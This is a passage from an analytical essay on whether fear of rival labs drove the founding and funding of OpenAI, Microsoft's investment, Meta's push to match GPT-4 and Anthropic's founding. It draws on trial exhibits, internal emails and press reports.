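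Brockman told the jury that the line was the "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports his earlier testimony that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation for his work at OpenAI, but that "it definitely mattered" to him. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. He also acknowledged that he never gave OpenAI the $100,000 he had promised in a 2015 fundraising email. Even a secondary financial motive could have decided his choice between a nonprofit and a for-profit, because that choice was close for him. His admission that the money mattered is consistent with what he and Sutskever told Musk about financial returns in September 2017, long before anybody sued him.

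Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* noted that OpenAI's published rebuttal did not address the line about $1 billion. OpenAI did publish long extracts from another entry, dated 6 November 2017, from which Musk's lawyers had quoted fragments. In it Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they formed a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie", and that "the true answer is that we want him out". The judge said these notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk, in a ruling quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk’s best evidence* (2026).

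OpenAI reads the entry the other way. By its account, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, which included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit for some time. OpenAI says they never accepted, and that Brockman was explaining to himself why it would be dishonest to accept and then change course. The longer extracts give this reading some support. Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that Sutskever felt they morally should not be kicking Musk out. His ranked list of options began with a for-profit under an appropriate control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to do their own thing. But OpenAI chose these extracts too, and Brockman could have been tempted to accept and then change course even though he thought it would be dishonest.

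In the November extracts, Musk is the competitor who worried Brockman. Brockman was "really unsure" that things would end well if Musk started a rival project, which OpenAI says Musk seemed intent on doing at Tesla. Within two years of OpenAI's launch, its main donor had become a feared rival. The extracts don't mention Google, but that is weak evidence that Brockman wasn't worried about it, because Google may well appear in the sealed pages. In these extracts, though, he was mostly asking who would run OpenAI and how to pay for it.

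He also recorded a question about Musk's sincerity. Zilis had told him that Musk would not risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If Musk really believed that AGI would come first and change everything, the entry continues, "then why not?" The question is a fair test of anyone who says that AI threatens humanity, and Musk did less than his warnings seemed to require. Musk had still given more than the other donors, and according to the same entry, he complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash.

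### Tesla as the answer to Google

OpenAI says that in the autumn of 2017 Musk began telling the others that they could succeed only by merging OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman's journal entry of 6 November, which says "we prefer the non-profit to tesla", supports that timing. Musk had therefore been arguing for the merger for about three months when he warned on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. The chart of conference papers that prompted his warning gave him new evidence for a plan he already had.

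The founders were still considering other plans that month, including raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk first supported this and then changed his mind. He rejected it in his email of 31 January because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

That afternoon Musk asked Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work, what he thought would make sense. Karpathy replied just before midnight, putting DeepMind's operating costs for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting compute, while its parent company had earned around $20 billion. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach that scale with its current funding. A for-profit might bring in investors, he thought, but building a product would take a long time and distract the researchers. The most promising option he saw was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which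 would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up the development of self-driving cars, and revenue from the cars would fund the AI work.

Karpathy also made an argument that weakened the case for OpenAI as it then operated. If a laboratory cannot seriously compete with Google but keeps publishing its research, he wrote, it might be "making things worse and helping them out 'for free'", because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply it at larger scale. Six months earlier, in his update of 20 July 2017, Sutskever had listed an example among the fortnight's good news. DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump.

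Karpathy's point is strong because it meant that OpenAI, intended as a counterweight to Google, might be helping Google reach AGI sooner. Defenders of open research could answer that DeepMind would soon have found a similar algorithm, and that publication also helps universities and smaller companies. But if OpenAI had almost no chance of winning, even a little help to Google would outweigh that benefit. Karpathy used the point to argue for a larger OpenAI, though it would equally have supported publishing less, or giving up on the race and working only on safety.

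Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Even then he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but "It just isn't zero". Musk ran Tesla and was its largest shareholder, so the plan would have given him the control that the others had refused him in September. Karpathy worked for Musk, and his plan would have helped his own department. They may both have been right about the money, but this was the second time in six months that Musk had used the danger from Google to argue for a project under his command.

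An email from Musk to Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, gives some sign that he believed this. In the email, which became a trial exhibit, Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind". Newell had no say over a merger with Tesla, so Musk had less reason to exaggerate to him.

Brockman had sent his answer an hour before Karpathy's. He wanted to expand OpenAI from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later, with its own chips and a massive data center. But he also set a limit on the race, which nobody else in these emails did. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He thought OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He wrote that OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI and would not "destroy the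 world in a down-to-the-wire race" to do so.

Taken literally, this means that Brockman would rather let Google win than win by taking reckless risks. Race reasoning usually recommends the opposite near the finish. But he put it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "Our biggest tool", and wrote that OpenAI needed to "communicate" this outlook. He listed trying to remain a nonprofit under the same heading. Musk had said something similar on a call in September, when he said that in leaving the nonprofit form they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Both men saw a reputation for restraint as useful. Brockman may also have believed in restraint, and it is some evidence of his sincerity that he wrote this privately to Musk, who had just demanded "immediate and dramatic action".

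The others did not want to work at Tesla. Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February, told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions, and said he would build advanced AI at Tesla.

### The promise to stop competing

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles that he planned to release the following week. According to the draft, OpenAI's founders were worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

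This promise is unusual for a technology company, and it makes Brockman's January remark a public commitment. It is also compatible with what the founders had written about DeepMind, since they promised help only to a good rival, and OpenAI would presumably decide which rivals were good.

In 2018, DeepMind was the project most likely to come close to building AGI first. Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Hassabis, and Brockman had recently dismissed the safety work at other, unnamed institutions as a "fig leaf". They would probably have had to change their minds about DeepMind before calling it value-aligned. Nobody in the published emails asked whether DeepMind would qualify, or what it would have to do to qualify. The founders' answers would have shown whether they wanted DeepMind to become safer or mainly wanted to overtake it.

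The draft also argued for staying in the race. It said that to have any effect on AGI's impact, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Someone could believe this and still honor the promise, but the two commitments would conflict in practice. Staying at the cutting edge was expensive, and Altman was already looking for investors to pay for it. Zilis had told Musk on 25 March, eight days before he saw the draft, that Altman was designing a deal for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. By late April, Altman hoped to begin the first round within four to six weeks.

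### "Not 1%"

Altman told Musk on 17 December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even with aggressive growth. He was also working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI had been renting computers from Google, the company its founders feared most. That arrangement was convenient, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of an emergency.

Musk sent a longer reply on 26 December. He wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX.

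OpenAI could not protect anyone from Google if it had no chance of catching up. If Musk believed his figure, OpenAI had to either grow enormously or abandon its original purpose, and he gave it both options in his email. He no longer sat on the board and had his own AI project at Tesla, so "forget it" would have suited him well enough. OpenAI chose to grow, and its lawyers later relied on the email to answer his complaint that it had turned a charity into a business.

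The table sets out how the founders used rivals in these three years.

| Date | Rival named | Request it supported | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 February 2016 | DeepMind | Higher pay and faster hiring | Recruits, largely at Musk's expense |
| 12 July 2017 | Google and Facebook, as measures of scale | 5,000 GPUs and exclusive chips | OpenAI's researchers |
| 21 July 2017 | China | To "change course", which Brockman took to mean a for-profit | The founders, as future shareholders |
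| 20 September 2017 | Hassabis, and then Musk | To deny Musk control | Sutskever, Brockman and Altman |
| 31 January–1 February 2018 | Google | To attach OpenAI to Tesla | Tesla and Musk |
| 2 April 2018 | None by name | To stay at the cutting edge, with a promise to stop for a safer project | OpenAI, or the safer project |
| 26 December 2018 | DeepMind and Google | Billions of dollars a year, or closure | OpenAI if it raised the money, Tesla's AI project if it gave up |
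| 6 March 2019 | None by name | Investors with capped returns | Investors and staff |

Almost every request was for more money, people or control, whichever rival the writer had in mind. This is weak evidence that the founders cited rivals to justify what they already wanted, because people usually write such emails to ask for something, and a founder who truly feared Google would have asked for much the same things. The requests from September 2017 and April 2018 are more informative because they included limits on what OpenAI or its founders could do.

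### The capped-profit company

On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive a limited return, the nonprofit would own anything beyond the limit, and its board would stay in control. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Vinod Khosla had led the first round. Altman added that he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment. Those talks led to the Microsoft deal.

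OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, double the figure Altman had considered a year earlier. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. Altman told Musk that the investors were all clear that they "should never expect a profit", and in 2019 most of them may well have doubted that they would see one. But the cap would affect them only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, so in most other outcomes their stake worked like an ordinary investment.

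In the draft, OpenAI explained the change by saying that spending on compute "in the field" was growing exponentially and that it had failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit. It named no rival, though other laboratories were doing much of that spending. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) similarly said that by 2017 it needed more capital than donations alone could supply. It received about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, compared with the $1 billion it had announced in 2015. Competitors were named at the trial, where much of Musk's testimony was about finding enough money to compete with Google and other for-profit developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

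OpenAI was short of money because of what it was trying to do. In September 2017 Altman had told Zilis that he saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, and that one donor, annoyed by the for-profit plan, might give more if OpenAI dropped it. With that much money, a nonprofit could have studied safety, advised governments and published modest experiments for years, but it could not have built AGI on the scale that Sutskever had described. In the published emails, the founders never seriously considered this smaller role, and the Charter called it insufficient. Google's spending helped determine how much money OpenAI needed to stay at the front of the field, but the founders' wish to be there explains the new company better than fear of Google does. According to Brockman's journal, at least one founder also hoped to become rich.

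The draft repeated the Charter's promise in a slightly different form. OpenAI was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a competitive race, even if its investors received reduced payouts or none. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stakes, and only directors without such stakes could vote when the two conflicted. These safeguards were serious on paper, but OpenAI now had shareholders and employees who would lose a lot of money if it kept this promise, which had not been the case before 2019.

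Musk raised no objection to any of this in the published emails. On 11 March, after seeing a Bloomberg headline about the new company, he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Altman replied "on it" seven minutes later.

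## Microsoft and Meta: rivalry in the internal mail of established companies

When Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, its executives were running an established software and cloud computing company and had no founding story to protect. They told one another plainly that they were afraid of falling behind Google. Four years later, Meta's AI staff wrote about OpenAI in much the same way. These messages are a useful comparison with the founders' emails because people will write that they have to hurry whether they fear for their market or for humanity.

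A founder who believes race reasoning should be relieved to learn that Google has become scrupulous about safety. An executive who is losing customers to Google would get no comfort from that, but would feel better if Google's products got worse. Nobody in these emails considers what would reassure him, but the writers usually mention what they expect to lose, which is nearly as informative.

### Sixty million dollars of computing for ten

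Microsoft's interest in OpenAI began with Amazon's involvement. On 12 December 2015, the day after OpenAI's launch, Satya Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" OpenAI had listed Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that Microsoft's Azure was trying to catch up with, among its donors. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the message among more than 200 documents, many of them newly released exhibits from Musk's lawsuit. Nadella also wondered how OpenAI could be truly open if it was tied to Amazon's cloud, a question of principle that he also had an obvious reason to ask as Amazon's competitor.

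OpenAI was then getting $50 million of computing from AWS for $10 million, under a contract up for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing over three years for the same $10 million. In the draft terms, which Altman sent to Musk on 16 September, Microsoft listed its goals as speeding up deep learning on Azure, attracting "a net new audience of next generation developers", and joint publicity. The draft described OpenAI as working "in such a way as to benefit humanity", but did not list this among Microsoft's goals. An internal slide deck from August 2016 gave similarly commercial reasons, including a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service.

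Musk wrote that the draft made him nauseous, mostly because it required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Microsoft dropped that requirement within days and still wanted the deal. OpenAI's discount was worth $50 million at list prices, but Microsoft projected a loss of only $15 million over the three years, according to an internal email in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

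### What Microsoft would not pay for

OpenAI used up the computing in half the expected time. In August 2017, after OpenAI's program had beaten top players at one-on-one Dota 2, Altman asked Nadella for help with the five-on-five game, which he thought would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, calculated that the new deal would lose about $150 million and called it a "non-starter". Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, whose managers were interested but would not cover the extra $35–50 million in credits he wanted.

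The executives took up the question again in January 2018, when Nadella reported that Musk was telling everyone that OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. They doubted that the breakthroughs were coming, and nobody asked whether OpenAI would handle AGI safely, as anyone who thought it both close and dangerous would have had reason to do. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical", and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no sign of a breakthrough.

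The Microsoft executives' disbelief that anyone would build AGI soon probably explains most of their silence about its dangers. People don't worry about how a rival will use a machine they don't expect anyone to build soon. So the silence is not evidence that the executives considered the risks of AGI and dismissed them.

Two passages in the thread touch on AI as a threat. Zander told Nadella that the public relations and marketing staff understood him to be against "machines beating humans" and would not support any push on it. The worry seems to have been about Microsoft's image. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at the company, suspected that OpenAI had chosen Dota "to show how AI can crush humans" because Musk wanted to demonstrate why everyone should be concerned about AI. Shum guessed instead that Altman's interest in beating human champions was "perhaps motivated by DeepMind".

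Horvitz and Shum were well-informed outsiders writing in private, and they disagreed about why OpenAI took on the Dota project, though neither claimed to know. Horvitz speculated that it was a kind of warning, while Shum guessed that OpenAI was imitating a competitor. Musk's own emails fit Shum's guess a little better, since he treated the Dota victory as a signal to expand OpenAI and said nothing in them about alarming the public.

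Microsoft's executives feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for AWS and "land with some big new innovation" that Microsoft's competition would share. He was concerned with who would get the innovation, regardless of how responsible Amazon was. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) first credited Zander's remark to Horvitz, then corrected the attribution.

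Fear of Amazon had led Microsoft's executives to accept a projected loss of $15 million to win OpenAI from Amazon, but they would not accept one of $150 million to keep it. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

Scott raised one ethical question, in an email of 7 March 2018, when he heard that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. He wondered whether its big donors knew, and doubted that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Scott testified in May 2026 that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, GeekWire reported. On either reading, he was concerned about donors' money and did not ask whether a closed, for-profit OpenAI would be more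 dangerous.

### "Very, very worried"

Fifteen months later, at 7:16 a.m. on 12 June 2019, Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates the best-known email about Microsoft's investment, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019). It became public as an exhibit in the antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) wrote about it in *Fortune* on 2 May 2024.

Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over game-playing programs. He changed his mind when they turned the same infrastructure to language, and he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft. Microsoft had tried to copy BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Google had published the template, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own version because its computers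 weren't up to the job. By the time Microsoft finished, Scott estimated, Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models.

Scott then wrote that a measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points, that the auto-complete in Gmail was "getting scarily good", and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. In the public part of the email, he doesn't suggest that Google was reckless, that it should not be trusted with AGI, or that anybody could get hurt.

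Most of Scott's email is redacted, including part of the first page, most of the second, and all of the third and fourth. The subject line begins with "Re:", so he was probably answering an earlier message that isn't in the exhibit. He could have written two pages about safety in the redacted text. That seems unlikely given what he emphasized elsewhere, but anyone who cites this email as proof that Microsoft ignored safety is relying on about a page of text.

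Nadella answered that evening, copying Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and called it a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this". His use of the present tense suggests that he already wanted the deal, whereas *Email Microsoft didn’t want seen reveals rushed decision to invest in OpenAI* presents Scott's message as a rude awakening for him and Gates. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on moving OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, and by March 2019 he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Scott also testified that Microsoft did substantial technical, financial and legal checks before committing.

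Scott gave reasons in the email for a decision that was already well under way, much as Musk had done for OpenAI's for-profit with his remark about China. But in Scott's case the worry was probably older than the email, because he described it in the past tense and had taken half a year to get BERT to work. Fear of Google may well have helped persuade Microsoft, even though this email did not.

### What the billion dollars bought

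Microsoft took its first step toward a formal commitment that same month, when Scott and Hood asked its board to approve the $1 billion. In their memo, a trial exhibit that GeekWire describes, they repeated the argument about Google. They wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had done with its training systems, and that without OpenAI it had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own program slow and risky. Scott wanted a demanding Azure customer whose needs would show Microsoft what to build. The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July.

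Gates disagreed with the plan and, according to Nadella's deposition, was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". Both the plan and Gates's alternative were ways to compete. Nobody in the published documents proposed that Microsoft respond to Google by asking for regulation or paying for safety research, which a company that only wants to catch up has no reason to do.

Besides Microsoft's fear of Google, OpenAI's offer had also changed since Microsoft refused it in early 2018. At that time OpenAI wanted cheap computing and offered little that Microsoft wanted in return. In 2019 it needed far more capital than donors would give, and it offered a stake in the capped-profit company, exclusive rights to host its work, and a commercial license to its technology. Nadella testified that he and Scott had also come to think OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other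 approaches. Microsoft might have accepted the new terms even if Scott had been much less worried, and his worry might not have been enough to make it accept the old ones.

Hood was unmoved by OpenAI's promise to limit investors' profits. On 14 July 2019 she wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure if OpenAI succeeded.

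The joint press release did mention safety. Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history, and GeekWire reports that Nadella echoed him and spoke of keeping safety at the center. In 2015, by contrast, OpenAI's founders had written about a dangerous rival in private and left it out of their announcement. Microsoft's disclosed internal mail is about market share, so its public statements about safety are weak evidence of its motives, though Nadella may have been sincere.

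Microsoft's money also complicated OpenAI's plan for ending a race. In March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" rather than compete with it. By June, an internal OpenAI memo recorded that "Major Decisions", including any merger, needed the approval of investors holding a majority of the capital. Microsoft, which had invested partly to win an AI race, supplied 85% of that capital and so had an effective veto over such a merger. However, investors had signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter first, and a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never refused a request for approval.

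Microsoft's fear extended beyond Google to OpenAI itself. By April 2022 Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion, and Nadella told colleagues by email that he did not want OpenAI to do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. IBM had made Microsoft's fortune by putting its software on the first IBM personal computers, and then lost control of the market. GeekWire's account of Nadella's testimony describes the email, which Musk's lawyer showed at the trial. In November 2023, when Altman's dismissal threatened to scatter OpenAI's staff, the worst outcome Nadella could imagine was that they would "go to our competition".

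Microsoft worried at different times about Amazon, Google and OpenAI itself. A new rival every few years is unsurprising for a business, which can lose customers to any company, but it would be suspicious in a founder who claims to be protecting humanity.

### Meta and the race to match GPT-4

Meta's messages from 2023 concern how good its Llama models had to be and what the company would do to get them there. They can't show why Meta first decided to build AI, because it had run an AI laboratory since before OpenAI existed. In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Meta's vice president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, wrote to the researcher Hugo Touvron, "Our goal needs to be GPT-4." Al-Dahle added that Meta had 64,000 GPUs coming and wrote, "We need to learn how to build frontier and win this race."

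A court unsealed these messages on 14 January 2025 in Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright suit brought by authors, and TechCrunch's *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI’s GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025) quoted them the same day. Al-Dahle had no such interest in Mistral, a smaller French company that, like Meta, releases its models for anyone to download. "Mistral is peanuts for us," he wrote. He ranked competitors by how good their models were. The passages that reporters quoted contain nothing about whether OpenAI was honest or careful, or what it might do with a more powerful model.

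Race reasoning would have fit poorly here anyway. GPT-4 had been on the market for months, so Meta could no longer build such a model first. If Al-Dahle had thought GPT-4 dangerous, giving away an equally capable model would have made the problem worse. He could reasonably have argued, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015, that free models stop any one company from controlling AI, but he didn't make that argument to Touvron.

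The race mattered in the lawsuit because of a source of Meta's training data, Library Genesis (LibGen), an online "shadow library" with millions of pirated books. According to *Inside Meta's race to beat OpenAI*, Sony Theakanath, a director of product at Meta, wrote to Joelle Pineau, a vice president for AI research, to weigh whether to keep LibGen for internal work, use it for benchmark results in a blog post, or train a model on it. Windows Central reports that, by Theakanath's account, the generative AI group already had conditional approval to use LibGen for Llama 3.

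In January 2025, authors suing Meta alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved the use of a pirated dataset, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). They also said that a Meta employee had admitted stripping copyright information from the LibGen files, which they called an effort to hide infringement. Mary Cronk Farrell's newsletter *Departing from history to share a very personal story*, a secondhand source, gives more of the filing. By her account, the approval followed an escalation to "MZ", and the argument for using LibGen was about matching the best models on every kind of benchmark. The conditions included searching the files for words such as "pirated" and not disclosing that Meta had used the files.

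If Farrell's account is right, competition was a direct argument for using the books. Al-Dahle's talk of winning is harder to connect to the approval because Theakanath's email is undated. Al-Dahle may have been setting a goal that sent people looking for more data, or encouraging a team that already had permission.

The conditions suggest that Meta's staff knew that using LibGen would look bad and might be illegal. Competition with OpenAI may have made it easier for them to do something they had qualms about, which is what Sykes and Matza meant by a neutralization. They needed an excuse for copying books, and OpenAI's lead was enough to provide one, even if nobody believed OpenAI was a menace.

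In court, Meta relied on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Bobby Ghajar, one of its lawyers, told Todd (2025), in *Litigators of the Week*, that such uses were essential for "technological advancement and creativity" and that stopping Meta would badly harm the public interest. He may be right, but he was explaining in 2025 why the law should allow what Meta had already done, and he appealed to the public good rather than the need to "win this race".

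Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. According to Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025), he found Meta's use of the thirteen authors' books so "highly transformative" that they could win only with decisive evidence of harm to the market for their work, which they had not produced. Chhabria added that they might very well have won by showing that a flood of machine-written books would dilute that market, an argument that Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) calls novel. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors’ revenge* reported that he also warned that his ruling did not make Meta's use of copyrighted material lawful in general.

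In the ongoing case, the plaintiffs say that Meta also distributed their books because it downloaded them with BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others. According to MLex, Chhabria let them add a claim in 2026 that Meta had helped other people infringe this way. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) gives 25 February 2027 as the date of the next major hearing. The court can decide these claims without deciding why Meta wanted to beat GPT-4.

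### The founders' emails beside these

Much of what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another resembles Microsoft's internal mail. Sutskever counted Google's GPUs in July 2017, and Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero in December 2018. Scott made the same kind of point when he wrote that Microsoft was years behind. In each case a competitor was ahead, and the writer wanted money to catch up.

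A few of the founders' statements have no counterpart in the published Microsoft and Meta messages. Musk objected to DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and Sutskever and Brockman feared that Hassabis could become a dictator. Both concerns are about what a rival would do with AGI, and people in ordinary competition have much less reason to raise them.

The comparison changes how much an early email about a rival should count. The invented example used earlier gave fearful founders an 80% chance of writing one, and other founders 50%. Scott and Al-Dahle are a reminder that ambitious people in a competitive business write this way all the time, so 50% may be too low. At 70%, the email would lift an even-odds estimate only to 53%, instead of 62%:

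P(F | worried email) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

An email about the rival's character would do better. Suppose that half of the fearful founders would write one, and only 15% of the others:

P(F | email calling the rival dangerous) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.075) ≈ 0.77

These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and two companies are too few to show how often people write such messages. Lawyers also chose these messages for cases about competition, charity and copyright, so messages about safety worries were less likely to become public.

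The 15% is the most questionable figure, because people write what their readers want to hear. A chief technology officer asking for $1 billion will talk about search results and Azure even if he is very worried about AGI. The founders who needed Musk's money were under similar pressure to share his fear of Hassabis. If that pressure raised the chance of such an email from 15% to 35%, the estimate would fall from 77% to 59%.

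## Anthropic's founding and its later statements

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and by early 2021 had founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Altman and Musk had started OpenAI five years earlier, at least partly because Musk distrusted Google. If the Amodeis started Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI, race reasoning had helped produce a second laboratory. Their early public statements emphasize research on large models rather than distrust of OpenAI, and competition becomes a prominent theme only as the company grows.

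### Why they left OpenAI

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to develop "large-scale AI systems that are steerable, interpretable, and robust". Dario Amodei said the company would deploy its systems eventually but concentrate on research for the time being. Jaan Tallinn, who had been a director of DeepMind until Google bought it, led the funding round. The announcement named no competitor and mentioned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 only as something the team had worked on.

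The absence of a named rival is weak evidence that Anthropic's founders had none in mind. OpenAI's 2015 announcement also named no rival, but private emails show that its founders were worried about Google.

Other accounts of the split give more specific reasons. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report from the day of the announcement, in which two people familiar with the split said it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune later wrote that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine OpenAI employees had followed the Amodeis.

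The founders were more diplomatic in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast interview from March. Daniela said seven people had moved over together because they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Dario said the bet was to scale models up and study safety at the same time, and that they had already been making it inside OpenAI. They eventually decided they wanted a whole organization built around it.

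These accounts are compatible, since a large investor can push a laboratory toward products, and a research group that dislikes the new direction may want to become independent. But the Amodeis were also recruiting, and had little to gain from attacking their former employer in public.

Dario Amodei was much harsher in private. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman that drew on notes Amodei kept about his time at OpenAI. Tech Brew quotes his conclusion, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, a newsletter article named after this line, says the magazine obtained more than 200 pages. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine described memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

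The notes make distrust of Altman a likely reason for Amodei's departure. They are weaker evidence of why he founded a company, since someone who distrusts his boss can join Google, a university or a regulator instead. To be reasoning in terms of a race, Amodei would also have had to believe that Altman would handle AGI badly and that he therefore had to build it himself. He may have written that somewhere in the 200 pages, but it isn't in the few lines these accounts include. Journalists also chose those lines for an article about Altman's character, so they are a poor sample of Amodei's thoughts about starting a laboratory.

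Otherwise, very little private material about Anthropic's founding has come out. As with DeepMind, the lawyers in Musk v. OpenAI had little reason to look for it. The court file may still hold papers about the split that have attracted little notice, but nothing public from Anthropic resembles Altman's email of 25 May 2015, in which one founder told another why they should build AI. Judgments about the Amodeis' motives therefore rest mostly on their public statements and deserve less confidence than judgments about the motives of OpenAI's founders.

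### "We shouldn't be racing ahead"

In the 2022 interview, the host, Lucas Perry, asked how Anthropic's work fitted into the race toward AGI. Dario Amodei answered that it was "definitely a balance". He said Anthropic needed large models to study their safety, but should not be "racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than other organizations'. He also said it should avoid creating hype, stay reasonably close to the state of the art, and set an example that might encourage others to behave well.

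He had a technical reason for wanting large models. As a language model gets bigger, its ability to predict the next word improves smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. His example was adding two three-digit numbers, which a model with five billion parameters always got wrong, while one with a hundred billion got it right 70 or 80 percent of the time. If dangerous abilities appear the same way, a researcher who studies only small models could miss them.

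The argument supports working with large models more clearly than it supports working with the largest. A laboratory that stays a year behind can study most of the same behavior, and its work leaves the public no worse off if the leading companies have already released models with the same abilities. To justify being at or near the front, the Amodeis also had to believe that a year's delay would make the research much less useful. Dario conceded in the interview that academics could do some safety research, including some reverse-engineering of models, with little or no access to large ones.

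The Amodeis had more experience of the alternatives than OpenAI's founders had in 2015. They had already tried doing safety research within a larger organization, and left because it made its decisions for other reasons. Daniela also wanted outside rules. She had worked at the payments company Stripe, where financial regulators were a constant presence, and said it "kind of blows my mind" that AI was still largely unregulated. In practice Anthropic put most of its effort elsewhere, and she described its policy team as about one and a half people.

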